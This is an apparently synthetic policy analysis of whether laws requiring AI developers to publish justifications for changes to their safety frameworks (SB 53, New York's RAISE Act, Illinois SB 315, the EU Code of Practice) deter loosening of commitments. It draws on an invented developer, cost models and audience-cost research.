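# Do Public Justification Requirements Deter AI Developers from Loosening Their Safety Commitments?

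## What the laws require when a developer changes its safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risk and what it will do with the results. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert help with building a biological weapon, describes the tests that would reveal them, and lists the safeguards the company will put in place before it releases a model that has them. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared five such documents: the RSP, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

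A framework is made up of commitments, which are statements that the developer will, intends to or may follow a given practice. Developers wrote these commitments themselves and can change them. Some revisions tighten a framework, while others loosen it by removing a commitment or making it less binding, for instance by changing "will" to "may". California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It allows a large developer to loosen its framework but requires the developer to publish the new text with a justification. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same justification requirement.

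Whether a public justification requirement deters loosening depends on whether outsiders can see the change, whether anyone then imposes consequences on the developer, and whether expecting those consequences changes developers' decisions. The statutes mainly affect whether outsiders can see the change. They penalize developers for failing to make required disclosures, making false statements, or breaking a commitment that is still in force, but not for loosening a commitment.

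### The rules in SB 53

SB 53 applies to few companies. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the statute). Its rules on frameworks apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

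A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model), the risks of using its own models internally, and how it revisits and updates the framework. Catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its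 developer or user.

Of these duties, the duty to comply with the published framework matters most for revisions. A developer that departs from its framework now violates the law, where before it had only gone back on a voluntary statement. The duty applies to a commitment only while it remains in the text, so a developer that wants to drop a practice has a good reason to change the text first.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification for the change within 30 days.

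A separate rule bars all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A false statement that a developer sincerely but carelessly believed would fail the reasonableness requirement.

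A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The statute gives no method for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that skips a promised test on three models has committed one violation or three.

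### One loosening, step by step

Larkfield, an invented developer, is well above the revenue threshold. In its framework, it commits to having an outside evaluator test every model that crosses its biological-weapons threshold before the model is released. Larkfield has such a model ready. The test would take six weeks, and management wants to release the model on 1 June.

On 25 May, management amends the framework to make outside testing something Larkfield "may" commission. This is lawful because Larkfield needs nobody's permission, owes nobody advance notice, and still has a framework that describes its approach to outside assessment, however thin that approach has become.

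On 1 June Larkfield releases the model. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time of release, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Larkfield reports that no outside evaluators took part. A reader could compare this with the old framework, which is still on the website, and work out that something has changed.

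On 24 June, the thirtieth day, Larkfield publishes the amended framework. It justifies the change by saying that outside testing took too long and that its internal tests have improved. If those statements are true, Larkfield has met the duty. It would also have met the duty by writing that a competitor was about to launch and that it did not want to wait.

The legal risk in this sequence lies in the interval between release and publication. The 30-day window seems to allow an amendment to take effect before it is published. But the statute does not state explicitly which version a developer must comply with in the meantime, and an Attorney General could argue that it is the published one. Larkfield would be in further trouble if it announced on 1 June that the release complied with "our framework" when it did not comply with the only published version. A cautious company would publish the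 amended framework before the release.

Larkfield would break the law if it released the same model, without the same test, before adopting the amendment. Suppose it releases on 1 June and adopts the amendment on 10 June. It has then broken a commitment that was in force on the day of release, and nothing in SB 53 allows a later amendment to cure the breach.

If Larkfield amends its framework in time but writes that outside evaluators had found nothing of concern in its earlier models, when they had reported serious problems, it has made a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk. A false statement of motive would be harder to pursue. If Larkfield cites a shortage of evaluators but its real reason was a rival's launch date, the Attorney General would need evidence of what management was thinking. Employees might provide it, since SB 53 protects those responsible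 for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report suspected violations to the Attorney General.

Finally, Larkfield might publish the new text without giving reasons. Once the 30 days are over, it has failed to publish what the statute requires, unless it can show that the change was not material.

### What SB 53 leaves open

SB 53 never defines "material modification", which makes that last exception a wide one. The framework must describe what triggers an update and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, but not how the developer decides that a change to the framework itself is material. The developer therefore makes that judgment first, and it becomes a legal question only if the Attorney General contests it. It is also unclear whether a definition is coming. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology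 must recommend yearly updates to the statute's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover "material modification".

The duty applies whether a developer tightens or loosens its commitments, and one revision may do both. The statute requires "a justification for that modification", in the singular, and does not require the developer to address each change separately. The developer also need not publish a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every textual difference between two versions, or keep the old version online. A revision account is whatever the developer publishes about a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. If the account fails to identify a material change to a commitment, it is a silent change, and readers can find it only by comparing the two versions. Researchers have measured how often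 revision accounts omit such changes.

SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification. It can be one sentence long, and nobody has to approve it. The developer need not offer evidence, estimate the effect on risk, or say what alternatives it considered. The developer may also redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years.

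When a law lets a developer publish its reasons up to 30 days after changing its framework, critics cannot respond to those reasons in time to stop the change. A model can be in wide use by the time anyone reads why the developer removed a safeguard. The requirement can still deter a developer that anticipates criticism.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety practice that developers must meet regardless of what they publish. The lawfulness of Larkfield's conduct never depended on whether the model was safe enough to release without outside testing. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature in September 2025 notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The closest thing to a limit is the list of ten topics. A developer that deleted its section on outside assessment would no longer have a compliant framework, but one that replaced a firm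 promise with a vague sentence probably would. SB 53 is a transparency-only law in the sense that it requires developers to disclose their commitments and adhere to what they have disclosed, but lets them decide what those commitments are.

### The European code and the other state laws

The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can choose to sign the EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as one way of meeting them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

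The Code's rules on revision, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are in some respects stricter than California's. For any update, material or not, a signatory must include a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. It must give the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models, unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. A signatory must also reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that its own adherence is weakening. The assessment must record any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them.

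The Code also comes closer to setting a minimum standard for the content of safety frameworks. Signatories commit to keeping their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and to proceeding with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This standard is soft because each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them and build in a safety margin. Still, a signatory that dropped an important safeguard could breach the Code even if it documented the change properly in its changelog, whereas it would have met the requirements of SB 53.

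The Code requires less public disclosure than California's law. Signatories need only publish summarised versions of their frameworks, and only "as necessary" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial edition of the full text). The changelog goes to a regulator, and the public may never see it. When a developer loosens its framework, an informed regulator can therefore read about the change within days under the Code, while customers, journalists and rivals can read about it within a month under California's law. Any deterrent effect would have to work through different people in the two systems. Official pressure in Europe has also been slow to arrive. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect.

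Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that follows California's law closely (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended version was Senate Bill 8828 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828*, 2026). Its Assembly counterpart states the justification duty in the same words as California's law, including the 30-day deadline and the term "material modification", which both leave undefined (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The duty applies from 1 January 2027.

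New York's law differs from California's in several ways that affect revisions. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which makes a vague replacement text somewhat riskier. A new office within the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the act, and these could define "material modification" or ask developers to submit their frameworks. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These maximums are a tenth of those in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

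Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also contains the 30-day justification duty, and its penalties match New York's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the obligation to have a framework starts a year later. The subsection on revisions has no start date of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates all the framework obligations from 1 January 2028, which is the natural reading because the duty to justify changes presupposes a framework that the law requires.

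| Instrument | Trigger | What the developer owes | Who receives it, and when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Material modification | New text and a justification | The public, within 30 days | 1 January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Any update | Changelog saying how and why | The AI Office, within five business days of confirmation | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
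| RAISE Act (New York) | Material modification | New text and a justification | The public, within 30 days | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Material modification | New text and a justification | The public, within 30 days | 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the justification duty. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation from the requirements. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor who compares two versions of a framework will have to decide which changes were material, which no outsider has to do under the California or New York statutes. The audit could therefore reveal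 unannounced changes. It is less likely to improve the reasons developers give for changes, because the section sets no standard for judging their quality.

### What the drafters wanted from disclosure

California had previously considered a substantive safety standard. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that safety protocols were necessary but objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presents the new bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, using transparency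 to ensure both safety and accountability.

The version that the committee examined in July 2025 already contained the justification duty in nearly its final form. It also required a developer to publish its reasoning for releasing a model if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. The committee also proposed annual third-party audits, starting in 2030. The statute includes neither the audits nor the duty to explain risky releases. A Californian developer must now explain why it changed its rules, but need not publish its reasoning for a risky release that the rules allow.

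The legislature's formal findings describe aims for the act as a whole, but none mentions loosening or gives a purpose for the justification duty. The legislature found that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that legislation should track the frontier of AI research and alert policymakers to serious risks. It also found that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care. Deterrence fits under accountability, but the drafters did not mention it.

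*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace a year after SB 53 was enacted, gives the fullest statement of the law's rationale. It describes what it calls an evidence dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify their claims. One of the paper's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of their advisory group now works at OpenAI. The paper nonetheless says that SB 53 should not be the last word on how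 the United States governs advanced AI.

By this reasoning, a justification can be useful even if it deters nobody. Suppose Larkfield admits that it dropped outside testing because a rival had never adopted it. Legislators then know that competition is eroding this safeguard, and they can consider making it compulsory for all developers. The duty to justify the change didn't prevent it, but it produced the kind of information that the drafters wanted for later rules.

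This evidence is useful only if it is accurate, however, and the laws do little to verify it. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its own framework. There is even less provision for checking a developer's reasons for revising it. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue over a false justification, but it doesn't require any official to read the justifications.

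## How a duty to give reasons could raise or lower the cost of loosening

If no official has to read a justification, any deterrent effect depends on how a developer expects outsiders to react. Publishing the new text with reasons should discourage a loosening by making it harder to miss, but should also encourage it by giving the developer a chance to win over whoever notices.

### The developer's calculation

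Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer that wants to drop outside testing, would gain G by doing so. If outsiders notice, it pays a cost C in lost customers, departing staff, bad press or political trouble. Without a justification duty, the chance that they notice is q, and Larkfield loosens if

G > qC

Under the duty, the chance of notice becomes r. People who notice can now also read Larkfield's reasons, and a good reason removes a share m of the cost. Preparing the justification costs k, mostly in staff time and legal fees. Larkfield then loosens if

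G > rC(1 − m) + k

Some invented numbers show how the duty could raise or lower the expected cost of loosening. Suppose C is 100, q is 0.3, r is 0.9 and k is zero. Without the duty, the expected cost is 30. With the duty and a weak reason that removes only a fifth of the cost (m = 0.2), it is 0.9 × 100 × 0.8, or 72. The duty then deters any loosening that is worth between 30 and 72 to Larkfield. With a persuasive reason (m = 0.7), the expected cost is 27, slightly less than without the duty, when most people would have missed the loosening. The break-even point is m = 1 − q/r, or about 0.67. If the justification costs 2 to prepare (k = 2), the break-even point rises to about 0.69.

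The break-even point depends heavily on how visible the change would have been without the duty. If q were 0.8 instead of 0.3, a reason that removed just over a ninth of the cost would be enough to make loosening less costly under the duty. The duty should therefore protect obscure commitments more than famous ones that journalists already watch. It also doesn't deter loosening when the gain is very large. If beating a rival to market is worth 500, Larkfield loosens its commitment in every version of the example.

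Developers often explain themselves voluntarily, but the comparison so far assumes that they do so only when the law requires it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that developers had published some account of 15 out of 19 framework revisions, though some of these came after SB 53 took effect. A developer that is free to choose will take the option with the lower cost. If its reason is persuasive, it will explain itself at a cost of 27, with or without the duty. If its reason is weak, it will stay silent at a cost of 30 unless the duty forces it to explain, which raises the cost to 72.

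On this view, the duty has a smaller but more useful effect, because it makes loosening harder only for developers that would rather not explain their reasons. It could still make loosening easier if the legal requirement made those reasons more convincing. For instance, readers might trust a justification more because the law penalises false statements in it.

### Who could make a developer pay

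C stands for a long chain of events. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight American disclosure laws and described how such laws change behaviour. The law compels an organisation to publish information, users take it in and act on it, and the organisation notices their actions and responds. Users tend to act only if the information helps them get something they already want, reaches them when and where they decide, and is easy to understand. They also need a real choice. So a loosening costs a developer something only if someone notices it, understands it, cares about it and is able to act. If each of those four steps had an independent 70 percent chance, all four would happen only 24 percent of the time.

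Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County meet all these conditions. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers see it just before choosing. Revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by 1 percent at those with a C, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. State report cards on hospital safety failed because few patients knew about them and many had little choice of hospital.

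A revised safety framework looks more like the hospital report card. It is a long technical document that can change on any date, and readers have to compare it with an earlier version that may no longer be online. The justification may not help much because, as Zhu points out, it explains why a framework changed but doesn't necessarily identify what changed. Larkfield could write that it had "updated its approach to external assurance" and leave readers unaware that it had dropped a firm promise of outside testing. The chance that readers notice the change might then be far below 0.9.

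Specialist watchdogs can close some of this gap. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. But a watchdog's work has an effect only if people hear about it. Political scientists have found a similar dependence in studies of audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they threaten another country and then back down. Potter and Baum (2014), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, found that whistle-blowing about foreign policy failures works only where the public has access to mass media.

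Journalists can publicize a loosening, but they can do little to penalize the developer themselves. Public anger affects a developer mainly through its customers, its staff or politicians. Coverage can also encourage the wrong changes. A 1986 law made American manufacturers disclose how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released. According to Fung and colleagues, journalists widely treated the weight as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters", which encouraged managers to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the risk. A headline that counted loosened commitments could mislead in the same way, since dropping a redundant test and dropping all outside testing would each count as one.

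Customers can leave if a developer with a stricter framework offers a comparable product. They have less reason to leave than diners have to avoid a dirty restaurant, because diners risk getting sick themselves, while the harm from a catastrophic misuse of AI would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A large business customer might care more if it worries about liability or its reputation.

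Staff can understand a loosening better because they know what the company did before. They can also object or resign, and skilled AI researchers can do so more freely than most workers. One commenter on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about Anthropic's latest revision, wrote that people had made career decisions relying on the earlier policy. Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen few specifics. However, staff often hear about a change before the public does, so a duty to publish makes them only slightly more likely to notice it.

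Investors have a direct interest in a developer's profits and can sell their shares or refuse new funding. When the first figures on toxic releases came out, the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Those whose releases had attracted media coverage lost $6.2 million. But Fung and colleagues found little evidence of a lasting market response. Investors may even welcome a loosening that brings a product to market sooner, in which case this part of C is negative. They are most likely to object if they expect the loosening to lead to lawsuits or stricter regulation.

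Officials were the most important readers of the toxic release data. The figures had no apparent effect on house prices and little on community action, but they gave federal regulators evidence for the tougher rules they had wanted for more than a decade. California's Attorney General cannot penalise an AI developer merely for loosening its safety commitments, so the comparable threat is a future law, perhaps one that sets a minimum level of safety practice.

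Officials can also give outsiders leverage. American banks have had to disclose their mortgage lending since 1975, and community groups used the figures to press banks to lend more to minorities and in poor neighbourhoods. The groups had leverage because regulators considered a bank's lending record when it asked for permission to merge. SB 53 gives safety groups no such leverage, because a developer does not need any approval that the groups could oppose.

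The duty can work even if none of these people act, as long as the developer expects them to. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic releases nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutritional labels became compulsory. Fung and colleagues compare this anticipation to the deterrent effect of ordinary regulation.

### How the duty could fail or backfire

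Theories of audience costs assume that people punish inconsistency. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for evidence of this in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague. When they backed down, they could say that the opponent's actions fell outside the threat, or that they would respond later by other means. The public also cared more about whether the policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent.

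An AI developer can argue in much the same way. Larkfield might say that its internal tests now serve the same purpose, or that better outside testing will follow next year. Such arguments can persuade informed readers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe their first reaction to that revision as "rather negative" but say their view became more positive as they studied it.

Forgiveness is sometimes appropriate, because some commitments turn out to be mistakes, and a developer with a sound reason for dropping one should be penalized less than a developer with a bad reason. The duty works well if m is high for sound reasons and low for unsound ones. If readers forgive any fluent explanation, the duty deters nobody and may make bad changes easier. Outsiders often lack the information to tell sound reasons from unsound ones. For example, they can't easily check whether Larkfield's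 internal tests are as good as it says. Experiments on broken promises and threats give some idea of how readily people accept reasons, but not of how well they judge them.

The cost also depends on what rivals do. If every major developer has dropped outside testing, Larkfield no longer stands out for doing the same, and a customer who objects has no stricter developer to switch to. Suppose this reduces C from 100 to 40. Even with the duty and a weak reason, the expected cost of loosening is then 28.8, less than the 30 Larkfield would have faced if it had loosened alone with no duty. Rivals could loosen together under any law, but published reasons may lead them to do so faster by giving each developer an argument to copy. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

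Lawyers may also make the justification vague, because a specific statement could turn out to be false and expose the developer to a penalty. A sentence such as "We revised this section to reflect our evolving understanding of risk" would be hard to disprove. It would do little to excuse the change, but it would also give a journalist nothing to write about. People may come to ignore such statements. The Ash Center's *Transparency Policy Project* summarises an argument by Elena Fagotto and Archon Fung that people often ignore privacy policies, whereas calorie counts on menus do change behaviour, because they are simple and the customer has a real choice.

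Finally, a developer could leave its framework unchanged but stop following parts of it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, where an organisation keeps the formal structure that outsiders expect while its everyday work follows other priorities. Zhu applies the idea to AI developers' accounts of their revisions, but it fits the frameworks themselves at least as well. Suppose that quietly ignoring a commitment carries a 20 percent chance of exposure and would cost 200 if exposed, for an expected cost of 40. Openly amending the text costs Larkfield 30 without the justification duty, so it does better to amend. If the duty applies and Larkfield's reason is weak, amending costs 72, and it does better to ignore the commitment quietly.

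SB 53 prohibits quiet non-compliance, and its whistleblower protections should make exposure more likely. The justification duty therefore relies on enforcement of the separate duty to comply. Some evasion would be hard to prosecute, though, because frameworks leave room for judgment. Larkfield, having promised to test every model that crosses the biological-weapons threshold, could decide that its new model falls just short. Anthropic gave a similar problem as one reason for revising its policy. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that the safeguards triggered by crossing a threshold would have been so costly that it had an incentive not to declare a crossing.

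### Promising less at the start

A developer may decide not to make a commitment if it expects to lose something by dropping it later. Suppose that promising outside testing would bring Larkfield a reputational gain worth 25, and that there is a 50 percent chance that Larkfield will later want to drop the promise badly enough to accept any resulting loss. If dropping it would mean a loss of 30, the expected loss is 15, which is less than the gain, so Larkfield makes the promise. If dropping it would mean a loss of 72, the expected loss is 36, so Larkfield writes from the beginning only that it "may" use outside testing. SB 53, as a transparency-only law, would allow this.

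The political evidence supports this worry up to a point. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders almost always tried to keep their options open because they thought firm public threats were imprudent. But a promise that is damaging to break is also more believable, which can make it more useful. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated that countries with higher audience costs start more disputes, because their opponents expect them to stand firm and are more likely to back down. An AI developer would gain a similar advantage if customers or regulators rewarded it for promises it could not easily abandon, but without that reward, it is safer for the developer to keep its promises vague.

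A law requiring reasons could reduce how often developers loosen their commitments without making anyone safer, if it led them to make fewer firm commitments in the first place.

### How to recognise deterrence

When the duty works, a manager considers loosening a commitment, expects trouble and drops the idea. The framework stays the same and nothing appears on the company's website, so outsiders can't tell that anyone considered a change.

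The loosenings that do appear are also a misleading sample. Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, showed that studies of political leaders have the same problem. Researchers can observe the cost of backing down only when a leader incurs it, and leaders avoid backing down when they expect the cost to be high, so the observed cases understate the cost that leaders in general would face. The same would happen with ten developers who each stood to gain 50 from a loosening. If five have weak reasons and face an expected cost of 72, they hold back. If the other five have persuasive reasons and face a cost of 27, they go ahead. A study of the five loosenings would put the average cost at 27, although the average for all ten developers is 49.5. A mild reaction to the loosenings that happen is therefore only weak evidence that the duty fails to deter.

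Political scientists have partly solved this problem. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, used a statistical model of leaders' choices to estimate the costs leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco produced estimates for 125 countries by finding the level of cost that would best explain when each country started disputes, stood firm or backed down. These methods need a long record of decisions, but Zhu's collection contains published frameworks from only twelve developers, and only seven of those developers had issued more than one labelled version.

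If the duty deters loosening, it should leave some traces that researchers can look for, even if each has another possible explanation. Saying that deterrence is invisible is therefore not enough to explain every lack of evidence.

| Where to look | What deterrence would predict | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions around 1 January 2026 | A rush to loosen before the duty began, then fewer loosenings | New models or rivals' releases set the timing |
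| Developers on either side of the $500 million revenue threshold | Fewer loosenings above the threshold | Larger companies attract more scrutiny anyway |
| The loosenings that still happen | Larger gains or better reasons than before | Developers have become better at writing reasons |
| Obscure and famous commitments | A bigger drop in loosenings of obscure ones | Developers had already loosened the obscure ones |

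New York's duty will add little to these comparisons because it will apply to largely the same companies as California's. Researchers would also have to check whether new commitments had become vaguer, since that alone could reduce how often companies later loosen them.

Records of how developers made their decisions would be more direct evidence. Schultz suggested studying individual crises for signs that leaders had expected a penalty, and Snyder and Borghard took up the suggestion. The equivalent records for an AI developer would be board minutes, draft revisions or employee testimony. A record showing that managers dropped a plan to loosen a commitment because they could not defend it in public would be good evidence of deterrence. If the records instead showed that managers settled on the change and then asked lawyers to find a reason, the duty would have affected only the wording.

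## What experiments show about giving reasons for a broken commitment

Experiments avoid the selection problem that Schultz identified, because the researchers decide who breaks a promise and what reason, if any, is given. Political scientists have used them to measure how people judge a leader who changes course, and psychologists to study how people behave when they know they will have to explain themselves. Both bear on this question because a justification requirement could deter a developer from loosening its commitments by exposing it to criticism or by making its managers think harder before they act.

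### How people judge a leader who changes course

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs. Respondents read about a foreign country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the American president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, the president threatens to send troops but doesn't. American troops stay home in both versions, so the difference in approval measures the penalty for the empty threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, and the penalty grew when the president had escalated further before backing down. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent cited the president's inconsistency.

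*Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, used the same scenario in a 2014 experiment with 2,226 people recruited online, divided into six groups of 365 to 378. The researchers added a version in which the president promises to stay out and then sends troops. They also told some respondents that the president had changed course after receiving new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed with the change.

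| What the president said | What the president did | New information? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | Not applicable | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | Not applicable | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

A president who gave no reason lost 22 points in popularity for abandoning the threat and 12 for breaking the promise to stay out. Citing new information nearly eliminated the 12-point penalty. It helped more after an abandoned threat, leaving the president 14 points more popular than one who had never made the threat.

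The equivalent of m, the share of the penalty that a good reason removes, is about 0.8 for the president who sent troops after all and more than 1 for the president who backed down. Both are above 0.67, the point beyond which the duty to give reasons reduced Larkfield's penalty for loosening.

However, the president in this survey had an unusually good reason. The survey presented the new information as fact, and nobody in the story disputed it. Larkfield's readers would get the reason from Larkfield, perhaps alongside a critic's rebuttal. Respondents who read that the war was not in American interests also had a reason to approve of staying out that the comparison group was not given. Some of the rise from 29 to 65 percent therefore reflects agreement with the decision rather than forgiveness for the reversal.

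The survey combined two excuses, the new intelligence and the experts' agreement. Levy and colleagues tested them separately in a follow-up, and each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more. An AI developer could offer something similar, such as a test result showing that a safeguard does not work, or the support of outside researchers for the change. Levy and colleagues did not test a poor excuse, such as a president saying that other countries are backing down too, so their results can't show whether people distinguish sound reasons from unsound ones.

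Other studies also found that reasons help, though not always as much. Levy and colleagues took their wording from a 2012 experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, in which 39 percent approved of a president who backed down citing new information and 33 percent approved of one who had stayed out from the start. That difference was not statistically significant, so the extra popularity in Levy and colleagues' survey may not be a general result. *Is There a Trump Effect?* tested whether the pattern held in a polarised country, and found that a stated justification reduced the penalty for backing down even among the president's opponents. Reasons seem to help election candidates too. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and Backfire*, cites research in which politicians who changed position made up for the lost support with persuasive justifications.

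People also care whether the policy itself is good, as Snyder and Borghard found in real crises. In *Trade Rage*, Clark reports surveys in which Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay the tariffs. Customers who want a new model quickly might likewise support a developer that drops a six-week test.

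### Which broken promises people notice

The penalty may also depend on whether the promise was to do something or to refrain from doing it. If Larkfield stops commissioning outside tests, it is like the president who never sends the troops. If it releases a model that it had promised to hold back, it is like the president who enters a war after promising to stay out. Levy and colleagues found a smaller penalty for entering the war, but *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a replication of their study, found that people were no less supportive of a president who did so than of one who had been consistent.

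Levy and colleagues suggest two explanations for the smaller penalty. One is that the president's threat named the event that would trigger it, so respondents could easily see that the president had broken it, whereas they could read the promise to stay out as meaning "for now". If the same is true of safety frameworks, abandoning a commitment with a numerical threshold and a named safeguard brings a larger penalty than abandoning a general statement of caution. A developer that expects to change its mind then has another reason to write vaguely. Levy and colleagues did not vary how precise the promise was, so they did not test this idea.

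The other explanation is that people who read no reason assumed the president had one. Among these respondents, the share who thought it likely that the president had received new information was 8 percentage points higher when the president went to war than when the president backed down. People might also assume that a developer had a good reason if it loosened its framework without comment. A duty to publish a reason would remove that advantage if the published reason was worse than the one readers had imagined.

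Approval ratings are also weak evidence about revenue, because respondents gave up nothing by disapproving of an imaginary president, whereas a customer who leaves Larkfield has to find and pay for another product. The sample was also young, with 86 percent of respondents under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. Levy and colleagues got similar results when they analysed demographic subgroups separately, which makes the age gap less worrying. But no sample of the general public can represent the corporate customers, researchers and investors who could hurt a developer most.

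### How having to explain affects the person who decides

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how it affects judgment. Accountability tends to improve judgment when people expect it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. They then look for weaknesses in their own position before others can. Once people have committed themselves, accountability tends to make them defend what they have done. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability virtually always influences decisions, "but it's not always good".

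One of the experiments behind this conclusion is closely relevant to SB 53. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a scale, and half did so afterwards.

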